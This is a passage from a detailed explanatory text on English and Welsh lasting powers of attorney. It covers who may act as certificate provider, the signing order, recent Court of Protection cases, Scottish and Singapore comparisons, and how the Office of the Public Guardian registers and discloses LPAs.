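The ruling leaves some doubt about how much a certificate provider must do. Judge McCabe required an opinion reasonably held, while the passages of Lieven J's judgment quoted by Mental Capacity Law and Policy concern whether the provider had formed an opinion at all. The two tests could give different results if, for example, an old friend asked the donor two vague questions and sincerely concluded that the donor understood everything. The friend would have an opinion, but not a reasonable one. Lieven J approved Judge McCabe's approach, which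 suggests that the friend's certificate would fail, but she did not have to decide such a case. According to WTLR, nobody argued on appeal that X had formed the necessary opinion.

On this wording, an LPA can fail even if the donor understood it perfectly. The Public Guardian did not have to prove that KA had misunderstood her LPAs or that TA had put pressure on her, only that X had not done what was required of her as certificate provider. Conversely, a careful certificate provider may be satisfied with a donor who has capacity but has misunderstood part of the document. The LPA then contains the certificate that the Act requires, and the misunderstanding alone would not appear to invalidate it. Section 22 separately allows the court to act on fraud or undue pressure, however careful the certificate provider was. A certificate also cannot make up for a lack of capacity, as RD's case shows.

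### The order of signing

Regulation 9 of the 2007 Regulations, *The Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian* (2007), fixes the sequence in which people complete the form:

1. The donor reads the legal information in section 8, or has someone read it to them.
2. The donor completes the parts of sections 1 to 7 that apply and signs section 9 in front of a witness. In a health and welfare LPA the donor also signs section 5, on life-sustaining treatment, in front of a witness.
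3. The certificate provider completes and signs section 10.
4. Each attorney reads the legal information or has someone read it to them.
5. Each attorney signs section 11 in front of a witness.

Each step must follow the last "as soon as reasonably practicable", and the regulation sets no number of days. The OPG will not register an LPA signed in the wrong order. A certificate provider who signed first would be certifying the donor's understanding of a document that someone could still alter, perhaps by adding an attorney. The donor therefore signs before the provider, so that the provider certifies a finished grant, and the attorneys accept it only after that check.

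The certificate concerns the donor's state of mind at the moment of signing, so a long delay after signing weakens it. A certificate provider who first meets the donor three weeks later has to infer what she understood when she signed from what she understands now. It is simplest for the provider to be there when the donor signs, and the OPG's guide allows the provider to witness the donor's signature as well.

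Witnessing the donor's signature and providing the certificate are different jobs, even when one person does both. The witness watches the donor sign, then adds a signature, full name and address. The witness need not read the LPA, know the donor or have a view on whether she understands it. The certificate provider need not see anyone sign or have her own signature witnessed, but she must have found out enough to hold the three opinions. X did no more than many people would think a witness should do.

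### A private conversation with a donor

Joan, an imaginary widow of 81, owns her house and has some savings. Her memory has begun to slip. She has filled in a form for a property and financial affairs LPA, which appoints her son David and allows him to act as soon as the OPG registers it. Her daughter Helen is not an attorney. Joan has asked Anne, a friend and neighbour of nine years, to be her certificate provider.

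*Make and register your lasting power of attorney* tells Anne what she has to confirm and says she should discuss the LPA with Joan without the attorneys or anyone else present, if possible. Anne reads the whole form beforehand. She comes in the morning, when Joan is at her best, and David goes out. Joan has not signed yet. Anne's questions below are adapted from those suggested by Stone King, Hayes and the Society of Will Writers' *Back to Basics*.

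| Anne's question | Joan's answer | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| What is this document, and why do you want one? | It lets someone run her money if her memory gets worse. Her sister had nothing in place, and it took the family months to sort out. | Understanding of the purpose. The reason is also her own. |
| Whom are you appointing, and why? | David. He already does her tax return. Helen lives in Canada and agreed that he should do it. | Understanding of who will hold the power, and some evidence against pressure |
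| What will David be able to do? | Pay the bills and talk to the bank. He can't touch the house, because it is in her name. | Nothing yet, because she is wrong about the house |
| When can he start, and when could you stop him? | Once the OPG has registered it. She can cancel it while she is still well enough to decide. | Understanding of the scope |
| What would happen if you didn't sign, or chose Helen? | If she became ill, the court might have to appoint someone. David would be a bit put out, but he'd get over it. | Understanding of the purpose, and absence of undue pressure |
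| Who filled in the form, and did anyone tell you what to put? | David typed it. She went through it with him and made him change a line. | Absence of fraud and undue pressure |
| Has David ever been bankrupt? Is there anything else I should know? | No, and she can't think of anything. | Nothing else to prevent an LPA |

Joan's mistake about the house is serious but not a reason to give up. Anne explains that David will be able to sell it unless Joan writes an instruction to prevent him. Joan decides that he may sell only if her doctor thinks she can no longer live independently, and she adds this instruction to section 7. If she had already signed the form, she would have needed a new one.

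Twenty minutes later Anne asks again what David will be able to do with the house, and Joan explains the new arrangement correctly. Stone King recommend repeating a question like this when the donor has memory problems, because her answer may show that she has retained and used the information. If Joan had gone back to saying that David could not touch the house, Anne should have put off signing and suggested a professional assessment.

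Joan's answers about pressure are reassuring but not conclusive. Suppose David lied about Helen agreeing to his appointment, to keep his sister out of it. Joan would repeat the story sincerely, and Anne could not detect the lie from her answers. If anything seemed odd, it would be worth Anne taking five minutes to phone Helen, with Joan's permission. If Joan had answered the fifth question by saying that David would put her in a home, it would be wrong for Anne to sign.

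Once the form is complete, Joan signs section 9 with Anne as her witness, and Anne then signs section 10. That afternoon Anne writes a note of the date, time and place, how long they talked and who else was in the house. She also records her questions and Joan's answers, including the wrong answer and how they dealt with it, and how Joan seemed. Wyard, writing for solicitors, advises recording why the answers justified the opinion as well as the answers themselves, so Anne adds a sentence or two of reasons under each limb. She keeps the note with a copy of the LPA, because a challenge may come long after she has forgotten the conversation. The challenge in *RI* came about nine years after registration (*The role of a certificate provider for a lasting power of attorney*).

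None of this is beyond an ordinary friend, and X could have done most of it by phone. Hayes accepts a call as the minimum if no attorney is present. But X had no answer from KA that could have shown her something was wrong. If she had asked KA whom she was appointing, and KA had named all three children, X would have known at once not to sign. KA could be happy with the LPAs whether or not she understood them, just as Joan would have said she was happy with hers before she learned that David could sell the house.

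## Who may give the certificate

Regulations made under the 2005 Act specify who can be a certificate provider. Regulation 8 of the 2007 Regulations lets the donor choose someone who has known her personally for at least two years by the day that person signs the certificate. She may instead choose someone who, because of his professional skills and expertise, reasonably considers himself competent to judge the matters certified. The Law Society's advice page *Can I be my aunt's certificate provider* calls the first kind of provider "knowledge-based" and the second "skills-based", and adds that skills-based providers can charge a fee.

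The first route depends almost entirely on how long the provider has known the donor. Joan's neighbour Anne qualifies easily after nine years. A neighbour who had done little more than say good morning to the donor for 25 months would also qualify, but an agency carer who had helped the donor wash and dress every day for 20 months would not. Because the two years must run up to the signing, the rule may also exclude an old schoolfriend who has only recently got back in touch. A provider on this route needs no training and does not have to consider herself competent.

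Regulation 8 gives examples for the second route: registered health care professionals, barristers, solicitors and advocates from any part of the United Kingdom, registered social workers, and independent mental capacity advocates, who represent people who lack capacity and have nobody else to speak for them. The health care category covers every profession under the main statutory regulators, so it includes dentists and optometrists, few of whom regularly assess whether people can make legal decisions. The Law Society describes a narrower group, professionals "who can show relevant expertise in determining mental capacity".

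People outside the named professions can also give the certificate. The legal executive who certified RD's LPA in *RI* belonged to none of them and relied on long experience with powers of attorney. Will writers can qualify on the same basis. In England and Wales a person can draft wills for a living without being a lawyer or belonging to any regulated profession, and many will writers sell LPAs alongside wills.

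### A friend or a professional

A friend knows what the donor used to be like, and may notice that a woman who argued with everyone about politics now agrees with whatever she hears, or that the daughter who has done her shopping for years is missing from the form. A stranger would see a pleasant, quiet woman who wants to appoint her son. A friend also charges nothing, which matters to a donor who is already paying to register the LPA.

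She may not know what to ask, though. It is awkward to ask an old friend whether she understands her own paperwork, and even more awkward to refuse to sign. X, the certificate provider in *TA*, had known the donor, KA, for more than 50 years, according to Mondaq's *Considering The Validity Of Existing LPA's*. Few people were better placed to ask why KA had dropped two of her three children as attorneys. But X was reassured that KA sounded like her usual self, and seems to have relied on their long friendship instead of asking.

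A professional is more likely than a friend to know the legal test, keep notes and be used to asking uncomfortable questions. But a professional may have only an hour with someone they have never met, which is little time to discover that she has changed. The legal executive in *RI* saw RD alone, but the court still found years later that RD could not have made an LPA. A professional can also fail in the same way as a friend. Legal Futures' *Private Client* reported in October 2022 that a criminal defence solicitor had been fined £6,000 for certifying two LPAs without the necessary checks. He said he had done it "as a favour" for an elderly client.

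These individual failures don't show how often either kind of provider gets it wrong, but they do suggest that the better choice depends on the likely problem. A solicitor is more likely to notice that the donor has misread a complicated document, such as one with several attorneys and a page of restrictions, while a friend is more likely to know if a relative has been pressuring the donor for months. Regulation 8 does not require the donor to consider this, and either kind of provider can certify any LPA.

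Both routes require the donor to choose the provider, which may matter because an attorney who could choose would pick somebody undemanding. In practice, a son who types the form may well suggest a name, and his mother may accept it without much thought. The regulation does not specify whether that counts as her choice. A provider who learns that the attorney found them has good reason to ask the donor how that came about.

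### Who cannot certify

Regulation 8 bars certain people from giving the certificate by either route, no matter how well they know the donor or how well qualified they are. It lists the disqualifying relationships without giving reasons, but the conflict of interest in each is fairly plain.

| Who cannot be the certificate provider | The likely conflict |
|---|---|
| A member of the donor's family | May expect to inherit, or may have taken a side in a family quarrel about who should be in charge |
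| An attorney under this LPA | Would be approving their own appointment |
| An attorney under any other LPA or EPA the donor has made, even one since revoked | May want to keep or regain control, or to bring in an ally |
| A member of an attorney's family | May benefit through the attorney, or find it hard to say no to them |
| A director or employee of a trust corporation acting as attorney | Works for a company that may earn fees from the appointment |
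| A business partner or employee of the donor or of an attorney | Has money or a job at stake |
| An owner, director, manager or employee of the care home where the donor lives when making the LPA | Has power over her daily life, and an interest in who will pay the bills |
| A family member of anyone in the care home category | Shares that interest at one remove |

A former attorney cannot certify the donor's new LPA, even if the former attorney has no actual interest in it. Suppose a donor appointed a friend ten years ago and later revoked the power, on excellent terms, because the friend was moving abroad. The friend is still barred, though she may now know the donor better than anyone outside the family. This rule spares the OPG from having to investigate old friendships, but it sometimes excludes the best available witness to the donor's state of mind.

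The list also leaves out some people with obvious interests. A neighbour who expects a legacy under the donor's will may certify if she is not family, and so may the attorney's employer or oldest friend. The rule on care homes does not cover an agency whose staff visit the donor at home, although she may depend on them just as heavily and have nobody else to talk to. A longer list would exclude more of these people, but it would also invalidate more LPAs because donors had not read all of it.

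### The problem of the "family member"

Two of the bars depend directly on who belongs to the donor's or an attorney's family, but The Law Society notes that neither the Act nor the regulations define "family member". The printed form rules out relatives of the donor and of any attorney, and lists spouses, civil partners, in-laws and step-relatives among them. Nephews and nieces are not on that list, but the form introduces it with the word "including", which shows that it is not meant to be complete. On its advice page, The Law Society advises someone whose aunt has asked them to certify her LPA to decline and send her to somebody else.

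It is harder to say whether an unmarried partner counts as family than whether an aunt does, because a couple may share a home and a mortgage without any tie of blood or marriage. The Society of Will Writers, a membership body for the trade, includes an unmarried partner, boyfriend or girlfriend of the donor or of any attorney on its own list of people who cannot certify. That is sensible advice, and a court would probably agree if the couple had lived together for twenty years. But few people would call a boyfriend of three months family, even though he may have a good deal of influence over the donor.

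X was TA's former mother-in-law. The form excludes in-laws, but on a strict view the divorce had left X as just a friend of the donor. She and TA might still have thought of each other as family, particularly if there were grandchildren. The decision in *TA* rested on X's lack of checks, so it does not settle whether the exclusion covers a former mother-in-law.

"Family" could mean relatives by blood, marriage, civil partnership or adoption. Donors could apply that test themselves, and the OPG could apply it without knowing how close the people are, but it would allow an unmarried partner of twenty years to give the certificate. The term could instead cover anyone whose relationship is close enough to give them a stake in the grant or a loyalty to one side. That reading fits the purpose of the rule much better, but a donor would have to guess how a judge might later describe her relationship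 with someone, and a wrong guess would make her LPA invalid.

Since the donor carries that risk, there is a strong case for courts to read the bar narrowly when reviewing an existing LPA, and for donors to read it broadly when choosing a provider. Most donors can avoid the doubt by asking someone else. That is harder for a woman of 90 whose friends have died and who now sees only relatives and their spouses. She may have to pay a professional because the term is vague.

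### *Re AR, HR and MH*

In 2026 the Court of Protection gave its fullest ruling on the professional route. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR, HR and MH* summarises the decision of Her Honour Judge Hilder, the court's Senior Judge. Three donors had each made one LPA for property and financial affairs and one for health and welfare, and Robert Cornford had certified all six. The Public Guardian brought the three matters as test cases, with 24 more on hold pending their outcome.

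Cornford was a self-employed will writer and estate planner. Rose (2026) gives his history in *Fraudster turned will writer "should not have certified LPAs"*. In 2013, under the name Robert Clive Pannell, he received a five-year prison sentence for defrauding a company and its creditors, and a seven-year ban on being a company director. In 2016 he changed his name and promised the Insolvency Service, which deals with misconduct by directors, not to act as a director until 2029. He then broke both the ban and the promise. He joined the Society of Will Writers in June 2020, and the donors signed their LPAs in late 2020 or early 2021. One donor had met him at a market stall.

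In 2023 a county court judge raised concerns about Cornford with Judge Hilder, who ordered the OPG to investigate. The Public Guardian then asked the court whether Cornford was eligible to give the certificates, whether he had satisfied himself of what he certified, and whether everyone had signed in the right order.

Cornford said that one of the donors was a personal friend, but the judge found that all three had chosen him for his skills as an estate planner, so he had to qualify on the professional route. This follows the wording of regulation 8, under which a friend must be chosen "as being someone" who has known the donor for two years. A professional chosen for his skills cannot rely on a friendship with the donor to save the certificate if his competence turns out to be doubtful.

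Judge Hilder held that it is the provider who must reasonably consider himself competent, and that the donor may rely on what the provider says about himself. She treated the professions in regulation 8 as examples only, but thought they pointed to regulated status or to experience of health or incapacity. She also held that a person is not suitable merely because he falls outside the list of disqualified relationships, since that list deals only with conflicts of interest.

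Cornford failed on both character and skill. According to Solicitors Journal, the judge regarded fraud as "simply incompatible" with a role meant to safeguard donors. Cornford's explanations of the directorships were evasive and contradictory, and keeping the conviction from his clients showed poor judgement. He had 33.5 hours of training in basic estate planning. He referred to the wrong test of capacity and talked about "best interests", which governs attorneys' later decisions, not whether a donor can make an LPA. He had made no notes at the time. He could not reasonably have considered himself competent, and that alone was enough to cancel all six LPAs.

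A certificate is one person's word about a conversation that often nobody else heard, so its value depends on that person's honesty as well as their skill. A convicted fraudster may have the skill to tell whether a donor understands the form, and may perhaps be quicker than most to notice that a relative is cheating the donor, but the certificate still relies on the fraudster's word. Cornford argued instead that he had paid his debt and should be "allowed to rebuild my life", as Rose reports. That argument came too early, because his conviction became spent, meaning that the law would disregard it for many purposes, only in November 2025, years after he signed. It is less clear how a court would treat a provider whose conviction was already spent when they signed.

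The ruling is also hard to extend to friends. The judge reasoned that fraud is incompatible with safeguarding a donor, and that applies equally to a neighbour with the same record. But the two-year route has no test of competence or reasonableness through which a court could apply this reasoning. A neighbour who had been to prison for fraud seems to qualify under regulation 8, although a court would no doubt look closely at what she had asked the donor.

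The decision does not settle how much training an honest will writer needs, because the case involved both a conviction and thin training. The judge said that 33.5 hours was well below what people expect of the listed professions. A will writer with a clean record, similar training and good notes could still argue that he had learned the right test and applied it. He might succeed, but his clients could not be sure of that in advance.

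Judge Hilder did not need to answer the other two questions, but she did so because the 24 waiting matters depended on the answers. On the second, she found that Cornford had not satisfied himself of what he had certified. His accounts of his conversations were generic. In one case, with relatives nearby, he had tested for pressure by asking the donor whether there was any, and a donor who was afraid of those relatives could hardly have said yes.

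The third ruling concerned the signing order, which is donor, then certificate provider, then attorneys. Cornford told clients to leave the date boxes empty and marked them with "Do Not Date" stickers, so that someone could fill in the dates once everyone had signed. The judge could see no logical purpose in this except to let people sign in whatever order was convenient. The dates on the documents did not match the evidence of when people had signed, and she could not be satisfied that the order was right for any of the six. Because the dates had already been shown to be unreliable, doubt about the order counted against the LPAs, whereas in *RI* the Public Guardian had to prove that the donor lacked capacity.

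The three separate rulings are useful for the cases still waiting. The first will apply to any LPA that Cornford certified as a professional, whatever its donor understood, unless a later court takes a different view of his record and training. Applying the second requires evidence about each conversation, and applying the third requires evidence about each set of signatures.

### A defect the donors could not see

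A careful donor would have had trouble finding out about Cornford's conviction. He had changed his name from Pannell, so a search for "Cornford" would not readily have led to it. He also belonged to the Society of Will Writers, which claimed to vet practitioners through "stringent entry and ongoing requirements". Rose reports that the Society told the OPG it would not admit anyone who had committed fraud, but that it did not ask applicants for previous names or spent convictions. Cornford's conviction was not spent when he joined. He said that nobody had asked him about convictions or given him a form, and that he had later told the managing director about his in person and kept his membership. Judge Hilder said that the Society needed to close this "procedural lacuna" if it wanted people to take it seriously.

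The judge did not blame the donors. She held that they could rely on a provider's own account of himself, which meant they need not have investigated him. But that did not make their LPAs valid. The donors who still had capacity could make new ones. One had since lost capacity, and the court made that donor's interim deputyship arrangements final, even though an LPA is meant to let people choose who will act for them and avoid deputyship.

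Hunters Law's *Lasting Powers Of Attorney* (2026) points out that faults like these may surface only when someone starts to use the LPA, probably after the donor has become unable to replace it. About five years passed between the signatures and the judgment. Another law firm's article, Anthony Gold's *LPAs In The Court Of Protection* (2026), says that low cost was part of what attracted people to Cornford, and warns that a defective LPA can lead to long and expensive proceedings. Law firms have an interest in giving this warning because they compete with will writers for the work, but the donors' experience supports it.

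The court had no reliable way to identify the donors who had understood their LPAs. The certificate was supposed to show this, and Cornford had left no reliable record from which anyone could work it out. Upholding all the LPAs would have spared the donors who had understood, but it would have meant trusting whatever the attorneys remembered, although nothing suggests that they had done anything wrong. Section 14 of the Act protects attorneys and buyers, but there is no equivalent protection for the donor, who paid for the certificate and was the person it was meant to protect. Regulation 8 sets no penalty for someone who certifies without being qualified to.

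### The second certificate

Under regulation 7, the original scheme required certificates from two people if the donor named nobody to be notified of the application to register the LPA. A named friend or relative who hears about the application can object to it. When nobody was named, a second independent conversation with the donor was presumably meant to partly make up for the loss of that safeguard.

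Notice and a second certificate provider catch different problems. Someone who receives notice may know that the attorney ran up debts in his mother's name last year, which a second provider would learn only if the donor told her. A second provider is better placed to discover that the donor thinks the form is about her pension. The second provider's opinion also adds less than the first's. If each provider would miss one bad grant in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 25. But a donor whose son has coached her will probably give both providers the same answers, so the second conversation would add little.

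The requirement for a second certificate ended in July 2015, when simpler LPA forms were introduced. It applied to donors who had found nobody to notify, among others, and made them find a second person outside the family, so it was probably hardest on people with few friends. It also meant that a fault in either certificate could make the LPA fail. A donor with one certificate from a careful solicitor and one from a man like Cornford would still have had a defective document.

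Since then a donor has been able to name up to five people to notify, or none, and needs one certificate either way. A poor choice of certificate provider matters most for a donor who names none, because the provider may be the only person outside the arrangement who discusses it with her before the attorney takes over.

### Scotland and Singapore

Some countries do not let friends certify. In Scotland, under the Adults with Incapacity (Scotland) Act 2000 and its regulations, the certificate must come from a practising solicitor, a practising advocate or a licensed doctor. The certifier must interview the granter (the Scottish term for the donor) immediately before the granter signs, and must be satisfied that the granter understands the nature and extent of the power. The certifier must base this judgement on personal knowledge of the granter or on consultation with someone who knows the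 granter, and must name anyone consulted in the certificate. The certifier must also have no reason to believe that the granter is acting under undue influence.

The Scottish rule uses both a professional and a friend where necessary. A solicitor who has never met the granter can question her, then ask a neighbour whether the answers sound like her. In England and Wales a professional provider may phone a friend of the donor, with her permission, but regulation 8 does not require it. Scottish law restricts conflicts of interest much less. The 2000 Act bars the attorney from giving the certificate, but has nothing like regulation 8's long list of disqualified relatives and colleagues. Scotland relies instead on professional rules to stop a solicitor from certifying for his own brother.

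Singapore's Mental Capacity Act follows the English one closely, but it allows only professionals to give the certificate: practising lawyers, registered psychiatrists, and doctors accredited by the country's Public Guardian. Accreditation checks whether a doctor is prepared for this particular job, which the English list assumes from medical registration.

Either country's rule would have excluded Cornford. A donor can check in a few minutes whether someone is a practising solicitor or a licensed doctor, without having to judge their training herself. A regulator can punish a solicitor or doctor who does the job badly. But both rules would also have excluded X, and would exclude Anne, who did everything right. Neither rule would have stopped the solicitor who certified two LPAs as a favour.

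Under a closed list, every donor would need a professional, who may charge for the time, and some donors would have trouble getting an appointment. Hong Kong's low numbers under its old rule suggest that too strict a requirement can deter donors, but that rule required a doctor and a solicitor to be present together, whereas Scotland and Singapore ask for only one person. A closed list would change little for the many donors in England and Wales who already pay a solicitor to prepare the LPA. It would most affect those who fill in the form themselves and ask a neighbour to certify it.

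It is not known whether those donors would get better certificates for their money, because no study seems to have compared how often certificates prove unsound under the open English rule and under the closed ones. Court cases cannot settle the question, because they cover only the certificates that somebody had a reason and the means to challenge. On the available evidence, the Scottish duty to consult someone who knows the donor looks more worth copying than the ban on friends. It would add a second point of view when a professional gives the certificate, which is when the provider is most likely to be a stranger, and it would let Anne go on certifying for her neighbours.

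## What registration does and what the register shows

Even after Anne has signed Joan's certificate and David has signed as attorney, David has no power over Joan's money. Under section 9 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an LPA does not exist until the OPG has registered it, however well the donor understood it. In 2025–26 the average wait for registration was nine weeks.

The Act sets no deadline for applying to register. Joan can send the form off the same week or keep it until her memory gets worse. Waiting postpones the fee, but a mistake on the form may then be found only when she can no longer sign a new one.

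### Applying and giving notice

The rules described here are now in force, though the Powers of Attorney Act 2023 provides for changes. Either the donor or the attorneys may apply to register an LPA. Joint attorneys apply together, while an attorney who can act separately may apply alone. The applicant completes the last sections of the form and sends it with the fee. Under the Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations 2007, the OPG needs the original LPA or a copy certified by the donor, a solicitor or a notary. An applicant who knowingly makes a false statement about something material commits an offence and can go to prison for up to two years.

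Before applying, the applicant must notify anyone the donor named for that purpose. When the application arrives, the OPG sends written notice to the attorneys if the donor applied, to the donor if the attorneys applied, and to the donor and the other attorneys if one attorney applied alone. If there is good reason, the OPG must also arrange for someone to explain the notice to the donor in person, in simple language if necessary.

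The applicant's notice is the weak point, because under the Act an attorney who applies must himself write to the people most likely to object. The OPG does not send the letter for him. A son who fears what his sister would say has an obvious motive not to post it, though the offence may deter him from lying on the application.

People who receive notice have three weeks from its date to object. The OPG must wait four weeks from its own last notice before it registers the LPA. For someone the donor named, the three weeks run from the date of the applicant's letter, which may be well before the OPG opens the application. If the OPG took a month to open it, that person's time to object would run out before the four-week wait began.

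At the end of the four weeks the OPG must register the LPA unless one of the obstacles in Schedule 1 to the Act applies. It has no general power to refuse because it thinks the donor has chosen a bad attorney.

### Objections

The place to object depends on the ground and on who is objecting.

| Who objects | Ground | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attorney, or a person the donor named | An event has ended the power, such as the donor's bankruptcy, the attorney's death, or the end of a marriage between donor and attorney | The OPG | If the OPG accepts the ground, it cannot register the LPA unless the court finds the ground unproven and directs registration |
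| An attorney, or a person the donor named | The LPA fails a legal requirement, someone used fraud or undue pressure, the attorney is acting or plans to act improperly, or the power has ended in some other way | The Court of Protection, with notice to the OPG | The OPG cannot register the LPA unless the court directs it to |
| The donor, if an attorney applied | Any, though she must state it | The OPG | The OPG cannot register the LPA unless the court finds that she lacks capacity to object and directs registration |

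The OPG therefore rules only on objections that a document, such as a death certificate or a bankruptcy order, can usually settle. If Joan had named Helen as a person to notify, and Helen believed that David had frightened their mother into signing, Helen would have to apply to the court from Canada within three weeks. Many relatives with a real worry but no solicitor would probably not apply in time.

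The donor can object much more easily, because she does not have to prove anything. If she objects, registration stops unless the court finds that she lacks the capacity to object. This is sensible, since a donor who objects to her own LPA has changed her mind about it. But her objection depends on the OPG's letter reaching her, and an attorney who lives with her may open her post.

Relatives whom the donor did not name have no right to be notified. An LPA donor, unlike an EPA donor, can leave out a relative who might interfere, or name nobody. A relative who hears about the LPA in some other way can still raise concerns with the OPG, which can itself apply to the court.

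### Faults in the document

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) must accept a document that differs from the prescribed form only in an immaterial way. It can deal with some other faults by letter. Its *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes an application that seemed to lack two pages when staff scanned it. The OPG wrote to ask for the pages, found them shortly afterwards and forgot to tell the customer, but registered the LPA on time.

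The OPG must refuse to register a document that appears to the Public Guardian not to comply with Schedule 1, perhaps because it has no certificate, unless the court directs otherwise. The court can treat a document that is not in the prescribed form as if it were, provided it is satisfied that the people who signed it intended to create an LPA. The OPG must also refuse registration if the donor already has a deputy whose powers would conflict with the attorney's, unless the court directs otherwise.

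If an instruction cannot work, the OPG has to ask the court to deal with it, because it cannot cross the instruction out itself. Suppose Joan had written that David could appoint his wife to take over from him, which the Act rules out. The court could remove ("sever") the instruction and let the OPG register the rest with a note attached, or it could forbid registration. Joan's actual instruction about selling the house limits David's power without breaking any such rule.

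These referrals are rare. The OPG's annual report records 965 court applications about instructions or preferences in 2025–26, or roughly one for every 1,650 applications to register a power. There were 1,220 such court applications the year before.

### What the OPG does not check

These checks cover what someone can see on the form: whether the right people signed, the dates are in order and the instructions make sense. Schedule 1 doesn't require the OPG to phone the certificate provider and ask what the donor said. A certificate from a friend who asked one question looks just like Anne's. In *TA*, the OPG registered both LPAs and learned how little X had asked only when it later investigated.

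If the OPG learned of such a certificate before registration, it would probably have to refuse to register the LPA, given Lieven J's ruling in that case. But the duty to refuse arises only when a defect "appears to the Public Guardian", and this defect would seldom be apparent from the form.

The number of applications makes a fuller check difficult, though perhaps not impossible. The OPG received about 6,300 a day in 2025–26. A ten-minute call to every certificate provider would take about 1,050 hours each working day, or 150 people on the phone for seven hours each. X answered the OPG's questions frankly, so a call would very likely have exposed the problem with her certificate, but calls would work less well against providers prepared to lie. Calling a random sample would take far less time and would give some idea of how many certificates are like X's.

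### Registered but invalid

Because the OPG does not test the donor's understanding, registration cannot prove that an LPA is valid. The OPG had registered RD's LPA, for example. Under Schedule 1 to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an official copy of a registered LPA is evidence of the document's contents and of its registration, but not that the donor had capacity or that anyone questioned her properly.

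Section 22 lets the Court of Protection review an LPA's creation before or after registration, and sets no time limit. If the court finds that a requirement was not met, paragraph 18 of Schedule 1 obliges it to direct the OPG to cancel the registration, even if the family has managed well under the LPA.

The court has more choice in cases of fraud or undue pressure. If it is satisfied that someone used either to obtain the LPA, it "may" forbid registration, or revoke the LPA if the donor lacks the capacity to revoke it herself. It has the same choices when an attorney goes beyond his authority or acts against the donor's best interests.

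It is a little odd that a careless certificate makes the whole LPA void, while proof that a son bullied his mother into signing leaves the court with a discretion. One possible reason is that a donor who still has capacity can decide, once free of the pressure, whether to keep the LPA, whereas a donor whose certificate was worthless has to make a new one.

The OPG can cancel a registration without a court order only when it is satisfied that certain events have ended the power. These include the donor's death or bankruptcy, and the death of a sole attorney with no replacement. A donor who revokes her LPA must tell both the OPG and the attorneys, and the OPG cancels the registration once it is satisfied that she has done what the law requires. If one attorney's appointment ends but the power continues, the OPG attaches a note to the LPA. The OPG has to go to court over a suspect certificate,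 as it did in *TA* and in *Re AR, HR and MH*.

Section 14, which protected RD's brothers, also covers banks and buyers, who cannot test the certificate either. Suppose Anne had been as careless as X, and David used the LPA to sell Joan's house to Mr Shah. If David did not know that the LPA was invalid, he is not liable for acting without authority. If Mr Shah did not know either, he keeps the house as if the LPA had been valid. This protection can apply even to a sale made after the OPG cancelled the registration, as long as they did not know the LPA was invalid.

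Mr Shah may later sell the house to a Ms Price, whose ownership would then depend on what Mr Shah knew when he bought it. She could hardly find that out for herself, so section 14 conclusively presumes in her favour that David's sale was valid in either of two situations:

- David completed the sale to Mr Shah within 12 months of the LPA's registration.
- Mr Shah makes a statutory declaration (a formal signed statement) that he had no reason, when he bought, to doubt David's authority to sell. He must do this before Ms Price completes her purchase or within three months afterwards.

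The protection covers David only against liability that arises because the LPA did not exist, so he would still have to answer for keeping the sale money. A buyer who knows that the LPA is invalid gets no protection, but on the wording of the section, a bank clerk's vague unease would probably not be enough to remove the bank's protection.

Joan bears most of the remaining risk. She cannot recover the house from Mr Shah, and if David has spent the money, a claim against him may be worth very little. Section 14 applies only to registered documents, so an invalid LPA can be more dangerous to her once it is registered. There is still a good reason for the rule. Without it, a cautious bank might want its own evidence of the donor's understanding before every large payment, and honest attorneys would find it hard to pay for care.

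### Searching the register

The OPG keeps registers of LPAs, EPAs, deputies and the guardians the High Court appoints for missing people. The 2007 Regulations let anyone request a search, and do not require the donor to consent or the OPG to tell her about it. The search is free, according to the government page *Find out if someone has an attorney, deputy or guardian*.

The Office of the Public Guardian's *Requesting a search of the Public Guardian registers* (2019) requires the applicant to give the donor's name, date of birth and address. The OPG discloses an entry only if the name and date of birth match. This makes casual browsing difficult, but a neighbour who knows the donor's date of birth could probably find the entry.

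The application form, the Office of the Public Guardian's *Find out if someone has a registered attorney or deputy*, lists what a search of the LPA register can reveal:

- the donor's name and date of birth;
- the attorneys' names and how the donor appointed them to act, for example jointly;
- whether the LPA covers property and finances or health and welfare;
- the date of registration, and whether the LPA is still registered;
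- whether it contains any restrictions.

Under the 2019 policy, the OPG discloses whether restrictions exist but not what they are. Someone searching for Joan's LPA would learn that David's power is limited, but not that the limit concerns the house.

The list does not include the certificate provider or the people the donor chose to be notified. Helen could therefore find out that David is the only attorney, but not that Anne certified the LPA, so she would not know whom to ask about the conversation. She could request further information, and the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) would consider her connection with Joan, her reasons, any benefit or harm to Joan, and why she could not ask Joan directly. The OPG's *Urgent enquiries* gives local authorities, police and NHS staff a faster route when they have safeguarding concerns, are investigating crime or are trying to trace relatives.

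A search of the register does not show LPAs that the OPG is still registering. A relative whom the donor did not name therefore cannot learn of an LPA from the register during the weeks when an objection could stop the LPA. By the time the entry appears, the attorney may already be able to use the power.

A blank result also does not prove that nobody has authority. The attorney may be using an old EPA that does not yet need registering, or the applicant may have got the donor's date of birth wrong. The government's search page gives a response time of up to five working days, but the Office of the Public Guardian's *Your questions answered* (2025) says a search can take up to ten.

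### Showing an LPA to a bank

A bank usually needs a quick way to check a particular LPA that an attorney says he has. The OPG's guidance recommends its online service because it gives the bank a summary immediately. When the OPG registers an LPA, it sends the donor and the attorneys an activation key. They use the key to open an account with *Use a lasting power of attorney* and create an access code for the bank. Bank staff enter the code in a companion service, *View a lasting power of attorney*, to see the summary.

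Each code gives access to one LPA. It lasts 30 days, according to a Ministry of Justice answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. The donor can also see which organisations have received access and how the other people named on the LPA are using the service. If Joan logged in and found a code for a bank she had never used, she would know to ask David about it, but she would have to be well enough to log in.

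The OPG's leaflet *The Use an LPA and View an LPA services* points out that the details in the online summary are up to date. This is an advantage over a paper LPA, which looks the same after the donor revokes it and which an attorney who has lost his authority may not return promptly.

The service covers only LPAs that the OPG registered on or after 1 January 2016. Attorneys under older LPAs and under EPAs have to rely on paper, and organisations can check an older power by asking for a search of the register.

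The service can show that the OPG has registered an LPA and has not cancelled it. It cannot show that the LPA is valid, so the Ministry overstated what the service does when it answered that third parties can use the code to see whether an LPA is "valid or not". KA's LPAs would have appeared as registered for as long as nobody challenged them. For most purposes the bank needs only the registration status, because section 14 protects it if it sees a registered LPA and does not know of anything wrong.

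### Applications, fees and rejections

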